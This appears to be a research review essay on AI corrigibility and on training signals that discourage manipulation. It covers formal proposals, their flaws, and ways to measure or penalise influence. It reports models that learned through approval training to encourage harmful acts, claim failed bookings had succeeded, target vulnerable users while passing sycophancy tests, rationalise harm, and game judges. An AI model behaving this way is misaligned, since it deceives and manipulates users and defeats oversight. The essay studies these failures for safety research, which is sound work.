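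#### How much error the theorems tolerate

In practice the AI would have to learn the five scores, and would learn them imperfectly. For the single-round game, Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has avoidable impact:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

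Here $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the AI's policy falls short of the best one. The $\Delta$s are the safety margins that the weights leave for deference, truthfulness and low impact. In the example these margins are 10, 30 and 10, so if both errors are 0.1, the failure probability is at most about 12%.

The theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history, although the abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, which would allow a few large mistakes among many good judgements. If the learned truthfulness score mistakes a single possible lie for a truth, the total for that history is wrong by 120 and the bound comes to about 112, which doesn't constrain a probability. Changing the weights can't fix this, because such a mistake always produces an error of $2\alpha_3$, which is always larger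 than the margin $\Delta_2$. A more capable AI is also more likely to find a lie that its developers' fact-checker misses.

For the guarantee to hold over many rounds, the safety margins also have to exceed the value the AI places on everything it could gain later. That value depends on $\gamma$, which is how much the AI values a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight can't achieve this if $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more, and suggests limiting the size of rewards. The condition is even harder to meet for the low-impact duty, because its margin is smaller than its weight $\alpha_4$, while the weights of the top four duties add up to more than $4.5\alpha_4$. It holds only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1, which would mean the AI hardly plans ahead.

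The proof of net benefit over many rounds also requires the task utility in the worst safe case to be at least $B$. If we count this utility per round, $B$ is the maximum, so every safe round would have to reach $B$ and the tolerated error would be zero.

#### Two impossibility results

Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, we can build an AI that violates corrigibility exactly when that program halts, so deciding this for every AI would solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable. This limits what auditors can verify about arbitrary AIs, such as one that an attacker has modified. It doesn't show that corrigible AIs can't exist or that the four requirements conflict. Nayebi also proves that auditors can efficiently check safety over a fixed number of steps.

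Another result is that no AI that maximises a single reward can be corrigible in every environment, because in some environments it can rewrite its reward to a higher constant. Nayebi uses the strict priorities to avoid this problem. But a weighted sum is still a single number, so the argument seems to apply to the five duties too if the AI can tamper with the total and cares enough about the future.

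### Human power as the only goal

Harms thinks it is a mistake to assemble corrigibility from separate parts. He compares it to growing an animal's organs one by one and stitching them together, which yields a dead animal because the organs depend on each other. He also expects any other goal, even curing cancer, to give the AI a reason to resist correction.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies Harms's alternative to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Such a model's overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. On this view, manipulation is roughly the opposite of empowerment, because it makes someone less able to shape the world according to their values. Manipulation can consist entirely of true sentences and can leave the person better off, so Harms's description rules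 out even the selective pitch. The description permits the explanation, and a corrigible AI would offer relevant information without being asked.

Harms distinguishes corrigibility from doing what a person wants. He imagines wishing on Monday that he will want to exercise on Tuesday, but not trusting an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that served his wishes might rearrange them anyway if it judged his mistrust unjustified. A corrigible AI would follow his instructions and leave him alone, even if his mistrust really was unjustified.

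#### The formula for power

Introducing the programme in 2024, Harms wrote in *0. CAST* that his intuitive notion could be "straightforwardly leveraged to build a formal, mathematical measure", though he also warned that the measure almost certainly failed to capture what he meant. The core of it is a formula for the principal's power. In a simplified form, let $f(v', v)$ be the outcome that the AI brings about when the person's actual values are $v'$ and her instructions express the values $v$. Both are independent draws from a fixed distribution of possible values. Then

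$$\text{power} = E\big[v(f(v', v))\big] - E\big[v(f(v', v'))\big].$$

The first term is high if instructions expressing $v$ lead to outcomes that are good by the standard of $v$. The subtracted term is how good the outcomes would be, still by the standard of $v$, if the instructions had expressed $v'$ instead. If her instructions don't affect the outcome, the terms are equal and she has no power.

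Suppose two value systems are equally likely. Satisfying either one scores 1 by its own standard and 0 by the other's, and ruining the world scores −100 by both.

| What the AI does | Score if $v = v'$ | Score if $v \ne v'$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the instructions | $1 - 1 = 0$ | $1 - 0 = 1$ | 0.5 |
| Talks everyone into the same instruction, then obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruins the world if instructions match actual values, otherwise obeys | $-100 - (-100) = 0$ | $1 - (-100) = 101$ | 50.5 |

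The formula correctly ranks obedience above persuading everyone to give the same instruction, which is what the pitch does to managers, but it ranks ruin far above both.

The minus sign causes this. When $v$ and $v'$ are the same, the two terms cancel, so ruin does not lower the AI's score. When they differ, the subtracted term describes a person whose instructions match her values. The AI ruins the world in that case, and subtracting −100 adds 100 to the score. People's instructions usually match their values, so in normal use this AI would ruin the world. It would also have a reason to make the ruin as bad as possible, because an outcome worth $-R$ gives a score of $(1+R)/2$.

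Harms found this flaw himself while working through a toy problem and published it in 2025. He discarded the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary example. He noted that none of his readers seemed to have spotted the flaw, though few people had checked the mathematics. He still favours corrigibility as the only goal, but is less confident that developers could notice and correct near misses.

#### Two attempts at repair

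The obvious fix is to drop the subtracted term, so that obedience scores 1 and the policy of ruin scores −49.5. Harms, however, worries about unclear instructions. If nine in ten of the people who might give a vague instruction share one value system, the AI does best by satisfying that system and ignoring the rest. And if most value systems would benefit from the AI having more resources, it might gather power on its own initiative until the person clarified the instruction.

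His other repair keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, $v^*$, for the person's actual values in that term:

$$E\big[v(f(v', v))\big] - E\big[v(f(v^*, v'))\big].$$

In the example, the policy of ruin now scores $-49.5 - (-49.75) = 0.25$, less than the 0.5 for obedience. Harms was still unhappy with this version because it is more complicated, keeps the minus sign, and doesn't clearly capture what power means.

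The minus sign is still dangerous, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the AI can satisfy one value system in a way that makes the outcome worth −100 to the other. If it always obeys this way, the first term is 1 and the subtracted term is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -49.5$, for a total of 50.5. So the AI would do what the person asked while making the outcome as bad as it could for anyone with different values.

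Neither repair deals with an AI that changes what someone values. The formula draws values from a fixed distribution, so its result doesn't fall when the real person acquires new ones. Harms relied on the separate penalty for departing from the null policy to prevent that, but he considers the penalty inadequate too. One reader concluded that the whole proposal depends on a notion of not manipulating people's values that nobody has formalised. A second reader agreed that this was an unresolved problem but wasn't sure it was fatal.

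Another reader suggested allowing the AI an ordinary amount of influence for each instruction. If someone asked to learn philosophy, the AI would teach it in a typical way, without steering her towards a conclusion or making sure that she never changed her mind. This would permit the month of reading that the null policy penalises. Harms liked the idea but saw a loophole. A propagandist might offer resources to AIs that instil certain values in their principals, and an AI could use its permitted influence to instil those values in exchange for the resources.

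### What rests on proof and what on assumption

| Notion | Excludes the pitch? | Permits the explanation? | Survives a more capable AI? | Trainable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | **Fails** for the selective pitch | Assumes the person never misreads it | Benefit proved, provided the AI can keep the person vigilant | **Fails**, as it needs her true values |
| Five ordered duties | Lies excluded by proof, but **fails** for true statements | Assumes a suitable impact score | Waiting proved, assuming no large errors in any score | Assumes developers can learn all five scores |
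| Power formula | Yes by calculation in the example, but **fails** for changed values | Assumes that informing people adds to their power | **Fails**, as greater ability brings worse ruin | Assumes a usable distribution of values |

The duties come closest to something developers could train. In 2025, Nayebi called the framework implementable and proposed an existing kind of measurement for each score, such as automated fact-checking for truthfulness and ordinary human feedback for the task. The workshop version drops that claim and describes the results as not a turn-key solution for current language models. The proposed measurements of truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), but an operator might talk to an AI agent for hours.

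Harms would rely less on a formula and more on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, but there is little evidence on whether this would work. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him, effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time, and the field needed experiments. Harms himself called the programme extremely dangerous and thought slowing AI development would be much wiser.

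## Finding a training signal for non-manipulative deference

Developers train language models largely on people's opinions of finished replies, and people give those opinions after the AI has influenced them. In the manager's case, training on those opinions would favour the pitch (8) over the careful explanation (5.4). A better signal would depend on what the manager would have thought without the AI's influence, which nobody observes.

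### Two worlds with the same records

The pitch is an easy case because anyone who reads the transcript can see the social pressure. Suppose the AI instead asks the manager to imagine himself ten years from now, never having launched anything that could fail. Few people would object to that request, but suppose it has the same effect as the pitch, so that he comes to value a flawed launch at +5 and always launches.

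In one possible world, he would have reached +5 by himself after enough thought, and the question only got him there sooner. In another, he would have stayed at −20 however long he thought, and the question implanted the new taste. The AI's messages, the manager's choices and his ratings are the same in both worlds. Call this record $D$. If $P_1(D \mid \pi) = P_2(D \mid \pi)$ for every policy $\pi$ the AI could follow, then for any loss $L$ that developers compute from the record,

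$$E_1[L(D) \mid \pi] = E_2[L(D) \mid \pi].$$

Training on $L$ therefore ranks the AI's policies in the same order in both worlds, although the correct order differs. By the values the manager would hold on reflection, asking the question is worth 8 in the first world and −2 in the second, while the explanation is worth 5.4 in both.

More records of the same kind don't help, because they are equally likely in either world. Developers who give the first world a probability of $r$ before they see any records should still give it $r$ afterwards. Asking the question is then worth $8r - 2(1-r) = 10r - 2$, which is more than 5.4 if $r$ is above 0.74, so the developers' verdict depends on the probability they started with.

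Developers could still collect other data, for example by letting some managers think about risk for a month without the AI. But they could never observe the same manager with and without the question, so they would have to assume that different managers are similar enough to compare. They would also have to assume that a month of thinking is a fair substitute for ideal reflection.

### What training on approval does

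In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from users simulated by other language models. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they retrained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

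The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, political questions and whether to try something harmful. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also left out the drawbacks of harmful actions and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

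Not everyone rewards harmful replies, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of the users with personal problems did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful replies only to them. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) were no different from the original model's.

The manager's numbers show why such targeting is hard to notice. Suppose 2% of managers are susceptible to the pitch, and the others would halt if they heard it. Explaining to everyone gets an average satisfaction score of 5.4, while pitching to everyone gets only $0.02 \times 8 = 0.16$. Pitching to the susceptible 2% and explaining to the rest gets $0.98 \times 5.4 + 0.02 \times 8 = 5.452$. The average rises by only about 1%, but training can still reinforce the targeting if the AI can tell the two groups apart.

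The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues also call one of their four settings unrealistic. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

#### An update that OpenAI withdrew

A related problem has affected real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

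The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The Decoder reports that the chatbot's memory feature strengthened the effect, and that neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small user tests detected the problem. Some experts had raised concerns about how the model communicated, but OpenAI released the update because the test results were positive. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

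Several things changed at once, so we can't tell how much harm the ratings did by themselves. But the episode shows that a company can watch for user dissatisfaction and still miss the problem, because many users like being agreed with.

#### How people rate influence

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, by their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They measured potential rather than actual distortion because transcripts usually don't reveal a user's true values. Severe potential was most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion.

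The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgements or actions. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values, often by expressing regret.

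The study suggests that training on raw approval would do little to discourage influence that leaves people with false beliefs. However, the ratings come from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a different reply. Many had also asked the AI to tell them who was right or to write their messages for them, so the study doesn't show that the AI was trying to steer anyone.

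Developers often train on the scores of a preference model, a separate model that predicts which replies people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. The preference model's scores didn't show the bias found in users' ratings, but they provided little training signal against disempowering replies.

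*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the causal effects of sycophancy in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned to a version instructed to treat their actions as justified or one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

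On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The two groups were about equally likely to describe their AI as objective or fair. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants.

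The live experiment compares two opposite slants, with no neutral adviser. The result shows which slant people reward, but not which group ended up with the more accurate view, because nobody knows who was in the right in these conflicts. The other experiment used written scenarios in which online readers had already judged the main character to be in the wrong. The agreeable answers again got higher ratings, and they moved participants further from the readers' verdict.

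### Signals that could replace approval

The alternatives to approval use either a judgement from someone the AI hasn't influenced, or one made before the AI influences the person or after the influence has worn off.

#### Withholding advice at random

Developers might estimate the null policy by withholding advice from a random half of managers. This measures how much influence the AI has, but not whether the influence is good. In the example, no manager launches when the AI stays silent, 54% launch after the explanation, and all launch after the pitch. A penalty on the size of the effect would therefore rank silence above the explanation.

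Asking both halves how much they mind a flawed launch would reveal the new taste that the pitch creates, which satisfaction scores don't show. But the comparison wouldn't distinguish the two worlds, because managers who never heard the question about the next ten years would answer −20 in both. They haven't yet done the thinking that might change their minds.

Targeting is also hard to detect from averages. If the pitch worked on only 2% of managers, and the AI used it only on them, the average valuation would rise by just half a point. The experiment also leaves managers worse off by an average of 5.4 when it withholds the explanation, and developers couldn't responsibly withhold a warning about a dangerous fault.

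#### Regret after a delay

Asking people weeks or months later whether they regret a conversation at least gives them time to see its consequences. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent messages Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs, sometimes after losing money or damaging relationships.

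Regret therefore works best as a signal when someone acts against values they still hold, and worst when the AI has changed the values or beliefs they would judge by. The manager who has come to like flawed launches won't regret one. Regret can also count against good advice. If he launches a sound project after the AI explains it honestly, and the project fails through bad luck, he may regret listening.

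A delay can help if the influence wears off, as most of it did in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. By the time of a survey some months later, many people would be close to their original views again. A delay wouldn't help if the manager talks to the adviser every day, because the adviser could keep renewing its influence.

Regret is also a sparse signal. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, and people who regret something may never return to say so. If developers trained on users' later answers, the AI would gain an incentive to influence those answers too. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, but their method was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

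#### Raters the AI has not talked to

Someone who reads a conversation without taking part in it may notice flattery that the user missed. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who is to blame. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000, but eleven AI models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. Training on the readers' verdicts would probably make the models less flattering.

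Williams and colleagues note the further advantage that the AI usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. But it can still learn tactics that work on annotators in general.

Outside raters judge whether a conversation looks acceptable to them, not what this user would have concluded alone. The Reddit verdicts, for instance, probably reflect prevailing American norms. Raters also can't tell whether the question about the next ten years revealed the manager's values or changed them, because the transcript would be the same either way.

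An AI trained against raters can also learn harmful behaviour that they miss. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the conversations about politics and personal problems, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

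#### Stating the intended influence

Developers could require the AI to state the intended effect of a message before sending it. If the AI honestly said it was about to make the manager enjoy risky launches for their own sake, he would refuse, because the pitch is worth −2 by his present values. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences might change once they can see sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

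What this signal measures depends on what developers reward. If they reward statements that people approve of, the AI will learn to describe its aims attractively. They could instead reward accurate forecasts. For example, the adviser might predict that its explanation will raise the launch rate from 0 to 54%, and developers could check this by withholding the explanation at random. This would expose an adviser that hid the size of its effect. But an adviser could also correctly forecast the effect of the pitch, so the manager would still have to see the forecast and be free to refuse.

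An AI's account of its own motives is harder to check. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, even in cases designed to make that hard to argue. The researchers had not trained the model on such reasoning. This suggests that a model might give a false account of its aims by justifying what training had rewarded, without any separate plan to deceive. However, written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its decisions.

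#### Approving each step in advance

A person asked to approve an action before it happens can judge it by values that the action hasn't yet changed. Christiano's 2017 post *Corrigibility* describes an approval-directed agent, which predicts how its overseer would answer "how happy would you be if I did $a$?" for each action $a$. The manager would give the pitch −2 and the explanation 5.4, which ranks them correctly. The manager could also object to the selective pitch's method even though the pitch leads to better decisions, and a score based only on outcomes can't reflect that objection.

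The AI has to predict how the overseer would respond if they knew what the action involves. The manager might agree to the pitch if the AI describes it as "a motivating chat about leadership". Christiano replies that an AI considering an action *because* it is manipulative should easily be able to predict that the overseer would object. That is a good answer if the AI uses everything it knows about the action to make the prediction, but a weaker one if it learned from overseers who saw only a short description.

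*MONA* (2025) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. MONA scores each step by

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The AI can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step.

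Suppose the pitch needs an opening message that seems pointless and carries a reward of −0.1 because it wastes time, but makes a later reward of 8 possible. Ordinary training can credit the opening with the total of 7.9. Under MONA, the opening gets −0.1 because the overseer sees no benefit in it, so the AI learns to leave it out. More generally, an AI has no incentive to learn an opaque strategy if it never gets credit for the strategy's result.

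*MONA* presents this as a trade-off. Cheating over several steps becomes less likely, but the AI can still cheat within a single step, which should be easier to deal with. The question about the next ten years is a single step, and an overseer might well approve it. Either the overseer must be someone other than the manager, or the manager must approve the whole plan at the start. If he approves messages one at a time, the first two will have influenced him by the time he judges the third. A separate overseer would make the AI less helpful in some cases, because the first steps of explaining something unintuitive may look pointless to anyone who doesn't yet understand where they lead.

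#### Predicting a slower process

Demski proposes training a system to predict a slower, trusted process. The research organisation Ought worked on the general technique this would use, and its *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes training fast systems to imitate careful human judgement. Ought wanted such a system to act conservatively or ask a person for guidance in unfamiliar situations.

In the manager's case, developers could give a sample of managers a month with balanced reading, critics on both sides and no adviser AI. They could then train a model to predict how each manager would value a flawed launch at the end of the month. An adviser would earn less reward the further it moved a manager's valuation from this prediction. Unlike any record of the AI's own conversations, these predictions could distinguish the two worlds, because managers would end the month valuing a flawed launch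 at about +5 in the first world and about −20 in the second.

This signal is the most informative of the six, but it has three weaknesses. Developers have to decide which process deserves trust, and a different choice of readings might give a different result. They can check the predictions only on questions the slow process has time to settle, and some of the most important questions might take people years. And if an AI searches hard for whatever the predictor scores highest, it will find the predictor's mistakes.

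Demski raises the same problem in *Legitimate Deliberation*, where he discusses AIs that maximise people's endorsement. He expects such an AI to exploit flaws in how people decide whom to trust. One remedy he mentions is quantilisation, which means picking at random from the better options instead of taking the best. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives the top score to one ordinary message in 10,000. An AI that takes the best message will always send that one. An AI that picks at random from the top tenth of ordinary messages will send it only once in 1,000 conversations. But picking at random also makes the AI's honest explanations worse than the best it could have found.

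In the same essay, Demski imagines an AI that fully trusts the beliefs it will have after people correct it. If it predicts on Tuesday that people will tell it on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down at once. This would partly solve the problem of fully updated deference. But the AI could manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, and it would trust that feedback just as much.

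Demski proposes that the AI give weight only to feedback it considers legitimate, which excludes feedback it got by manipulating people. But developers would then have to train it to recognise manipulation, which is what the training signal was meant to make possible. He accepts that this requires continuing research by people and AIs together, and hopes that AIs with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would help improve that idea. One reader replied that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, so slightly different starting points could lead to incompatible results.

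### What language models already know about manipulation

Language models learn how people use the word "manipulation" from a lot of text. Developers could therefore describe the standard in words, have a model judge each conversation against it, and train on those judgments. Byrnes expects people who work on language models to find this approach obvious. It doesn't need a formal definition, and it can account for methods, context and how a particular person feels about being influenced.

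Some evidence suggests that models can apply such concepts. When Sharma and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's severity ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. That is accurate enough to find patterns in a million conversations, but a rating one level off can still confuse mild influence with moderate. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, language-model judges recognised openly harmful replies but often missed subtle steering.

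Christiano argues more generally that judging whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing a good deception, so an AI that can deceive people should also be able to predict that they would object. On this view, the signal becomes more accurate as the AI becomes more capable.

#### When the AI trains against the judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary conversations can still be a poor training signal. Suppose it recognises 98% of manipulative messages, and its mistakes are independent. An AI that tries 100 different manipulative messages has an 87% chance of getting at least one past the judge ($1 - 0.98^{100}$), and training will then make that kind of message more common.

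Sharma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes classified identical advice differently depending on whether the reply added a phrase like "but you know best", a small example of what such a message might contain. An AI trained on these classifications could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

Developers should also keep the judge separate from the AI in training. The model that learned to justify harmful encouragement as good for the user would presumably judge its own replies leniently. A separate judge with a fixed concept of manipulation avoids this, but it may fail to detect manipulation as the AI becomes more capable. If developers keep updating the judge from current human opinion, an AI that gradually changes what people find acceptable will also change the judge.

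#### Beyond the training data

Christiano says his argument applies mostly to situations like those in training, and that an AI that has learned corrigibility is still exposed to the usual failures of machine learning. Yudkowsky doubts that people could rely on an AI's corrigibility at all, because an AI that seemed corrigible while less capable than people might behave in extreme and unforeseen ways once it applied the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano disagrees because he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than act as a rule it looks up and reinterprets.

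Byrnes's worry that the concept of manipulation would stop constraining a capable AI applies here too. He gives the analogy of the moon, which seems to follow him when he walks at night. This gives him a false idea of its distance, but he could still calculate a spacecraft's route correctly because he would use a different model of the moon for that. Similarly, an AI could label transcripts using the ordinary concept of manipulation, but plan its conversations using a detailed model of people in which the concept has no role. Good labels would then be weak evidence that the concept restrains the AI's behaviour.

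Developers could look for this failure by checking what the AI does as well as how it labels other conversations. Christiano considers adversarial training the most plausible remedy for unreliable predictions. Here, people or other AIs would search for manipulative messages that the judge misses, and developers would add them to the training data. This should work for disguised social pressure, because people can recognise it once someone points it out. Adversarial training would help much less with the question about the next ten years, because the people searching would not know how to label it.

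## Accepting degrees of deference

If developers can't train an AI that never manipulates people, they may have to settle for one that mostly defers. "Mostly" could mean three things. Developers could limit how much the AI influences a person. They could give deference limited weight against the AI's other aims, so that a large enough benefit overrides it. Or they could accept some probability that the AI breaks the rules outright.

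An AI can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Compared with silence, the explanation raises the probability that the manager launches by 0.54, and the pitch raises it by 1. Suppose developers cap this influence at an average of 0.6 across many managers. An AI that maximises how satisfied managers are afterwards would then give 87% of them the explanation and manipulate the other 13% with the pitch. This stays within the cap because $0.87 \times 0.54 + 0.13 \times 1 \approx 0.6$.

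### Measuring how much correction remains possible

Influence matters for deference partly because it can leave people less able to correct the AI. In 2021 Turner, who had proposed non-obstruction the year before, tried to measure that ability directly. His measure asks how much the policy a person follows now, at time $t$, reveals about the policy the AI will have at a later time $n$:

$$\max_{p(\pi^H)} I\big(\pi^H_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n\big).$$

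Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much we learn about one quantity by observing another, given the current situation and the AI's current policy. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the person could think of and carry out. The result is high if she could give the AI many different policies by acting differently.

In Turner's small example, a person and an AI decide whether to paint the walls red or blue. If she can set the AI to paint either colour, the measure is 1 bit. If the AI disables the terminal she would use to correct it, or always forces one colour, the measure is 0. Partial manipulation gives a value between 0 and 1, such as about 0.32 bits when the AI turns half of her attempts to choose red into instructions to paint blue.

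Turner argues that honest persuasion doesn't lower the measure, because the person being persuaded could ignore the arguments if she put her mind to it. But the manager could presumably ignore remarks about his timidity in the same way, and then the pitch wouldn't lower the measure either. Turner's model avoids this problem by stipulating which influences override the person's policy. One commenter objected that somebody would then have to define manipulation in advance, and the AI could use any kind they forgot to include.

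The measure also gives high scores to some terrible AIs. An AI that reliably does the opposite of what she asks still gets the full bit, and so does one that kills her just before adopting the policy she chose. Turner says the measure captures one part of corrigibility and would not be safe for a smart AI to optimise.

### Putting a price on influence

Developers could instead penalise the AI for influence. Suppose the AI maximises the later self's satisfaction minus $\lambda$ times the change in launch probability compared with staying silent. The table shows the scores for three values of $\lambda$.

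| The AI's policy | Score | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 7$ | $\lambda = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| Careful explanation | $5.4 - 0.54\lambda$ | 3.24 | **1.62** | −1.08 |
| Pitch | $8 - \lambda$ | **4** | 1 | −4 |

The explanation scores higher than the pitch if $0.46\lambda > 2.6$, and higher than silence if $\lambda < 10$. The AI therefore explains only if $\lambda$ is between about 5.7 and 10. It manipulates if $\lambda$ is below that range and says nothing if $\lambda$ is above it.

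*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the same balancing problem for constraints on an AI's motives. If a constraint has too little weight, the AI's reasons to seek power will override it. If it has too much, the AI may become so averse to risking a violation that it stops being useful. Carlsmith still prefers a finite weight to an absolute prohibition. An AI absolutely forbidden to lie could become preoccupied with the tiny chance that something it says counts as a lie, and an AI with several absolute prohibitions could find that every available action breaks one of them.

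The right penalty $\lambda$ also depends on how good the AI is at manipulation. Suppose a stronger pitch makes the manager value a flawed launch at +10 instead of +5. Always launching is then worth 10 to the later self, so the pitch scores $10 - \lambda$. It beats the explanation at every penalty below 10, and above 10 the AI does best to stay silent, so no penalty makes it explain. If developers had settled on $\lambda = 7$, the rule would fail with a weaker pitch than this, because the pitch beats the explanation once the manager values a flawed launch at more than 6.55.

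Better explanations don't solve this. The explanation leads only to sound launches, so it earns 10 for each launch it causes, no matter how often the manager understands it. The original pitch earns 8 per launch, but the stronger one also earns 10, so no workable price remains.

With these three options, the rule works over a range of capability and fails beyond it. But suppose the AI can also give the pitch only for sound projects. That policy scores $0.6(10 - \lambda)$ and the explanation scores $0.54(10 - \lambda)$, so the selective pitch scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is below 10. This happens because the rule penalizes the amount of influence regardless of its kind.

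This doesn't show that every graded rule fails. Developers could subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ for each point by which the AI changes the manager's valuation of a flawed launch. The explanation would still score 5.4, while the pitch would score $8 - 25\lambda$ and the stronger pitch $10 - 30\lambda$. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.16 rules out both, along with the selective pitch. If $\lambda$ is above 0.4, the pitch scores worse as it gets stronger. This rule has the same drawbacks as the null policy. It would penalize the AI for changes the manager had asked for, but not for a lie that changed only his beliefs.

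### Whether near misses repair themselves

Accepting a small probability of violations is more reasonable if the damage is temporary. An AI that manipulates someone in one conversation in 1,000 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 conversations. This may be tolerable if the AI then helps people find and fix the fault.

Christiano argued in 2017 that a sufficiently corrigible AI would become more corrigible over time. Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a mistake in those preferences would persist or grow from one generation to the next. But a corrigible AI prefers successors that share its *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano calls the region where AIs start out close enough for this to happen a broad basin of attraction,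 and compares building such AIs to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

The argument doesn't cover every AI that accepts correction. An AI might have almost the same long-term values as its overseer and accept correction only because that serves those values. According to Christiano, even a slight difference in their values could then make them adversaries. He also admits that some seemingly small changes would push a corrigible AI off course, so developers have to design it to make such changes unlikely.

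Manipulation is a hard case for this argument because it can damage the judgement meant to guide the repair. Suppose the AI's only fault is that it sometimes gives the pitch. The day after giving it, the AI asks the manager whether he wants this fault fixed. He is delighted with his launch and says no, so an AI that faithfully follows his preferences keeps the fault. To fix it, the AI would have to consult someone it hadn't influenced, or tell the manager about its tendency before giving him the pitch.

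#### Closeness in behaviour and closeness in design

Harms relied on the basin metaphor in his 2024 proposal, but wrote in 2025 that it had hidden a difficulty. An AI can behave almost perfectly corrigibly even if its design is far from a fully corrigible one. In his example, neural networks can get close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Such a network is in the basin, judged by its behaviour. But to make it fully corrigible, developers would have to switch to another architecture and build an almost entirely new mind, which might not be in the basin.

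Harms allows that developers might always be able to make progress through small adjustments, but he considers this a significant extra assumption and isn't confident that it is true. One argument for it is that an AI doesn't have to be stable under every possible change. A network with billions of parameters can change in billions of directions, and it would be surprising if all of them led back to corrigibility. But most random changes would make the network worse, so training and self-modification probably use relatively few directions, and only those need to be safe. This argument is reasonable for small updates but helps less if the next version is a complete redesign.

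#### Running out of feedback

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, makes a different objection, which also persuaded Harms. He imagines engineers who have to build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They quickly fix the leaks and the drag, but they can't learn from more lake tests whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They have to work out how the ocean differs from the lake and design for the difference.

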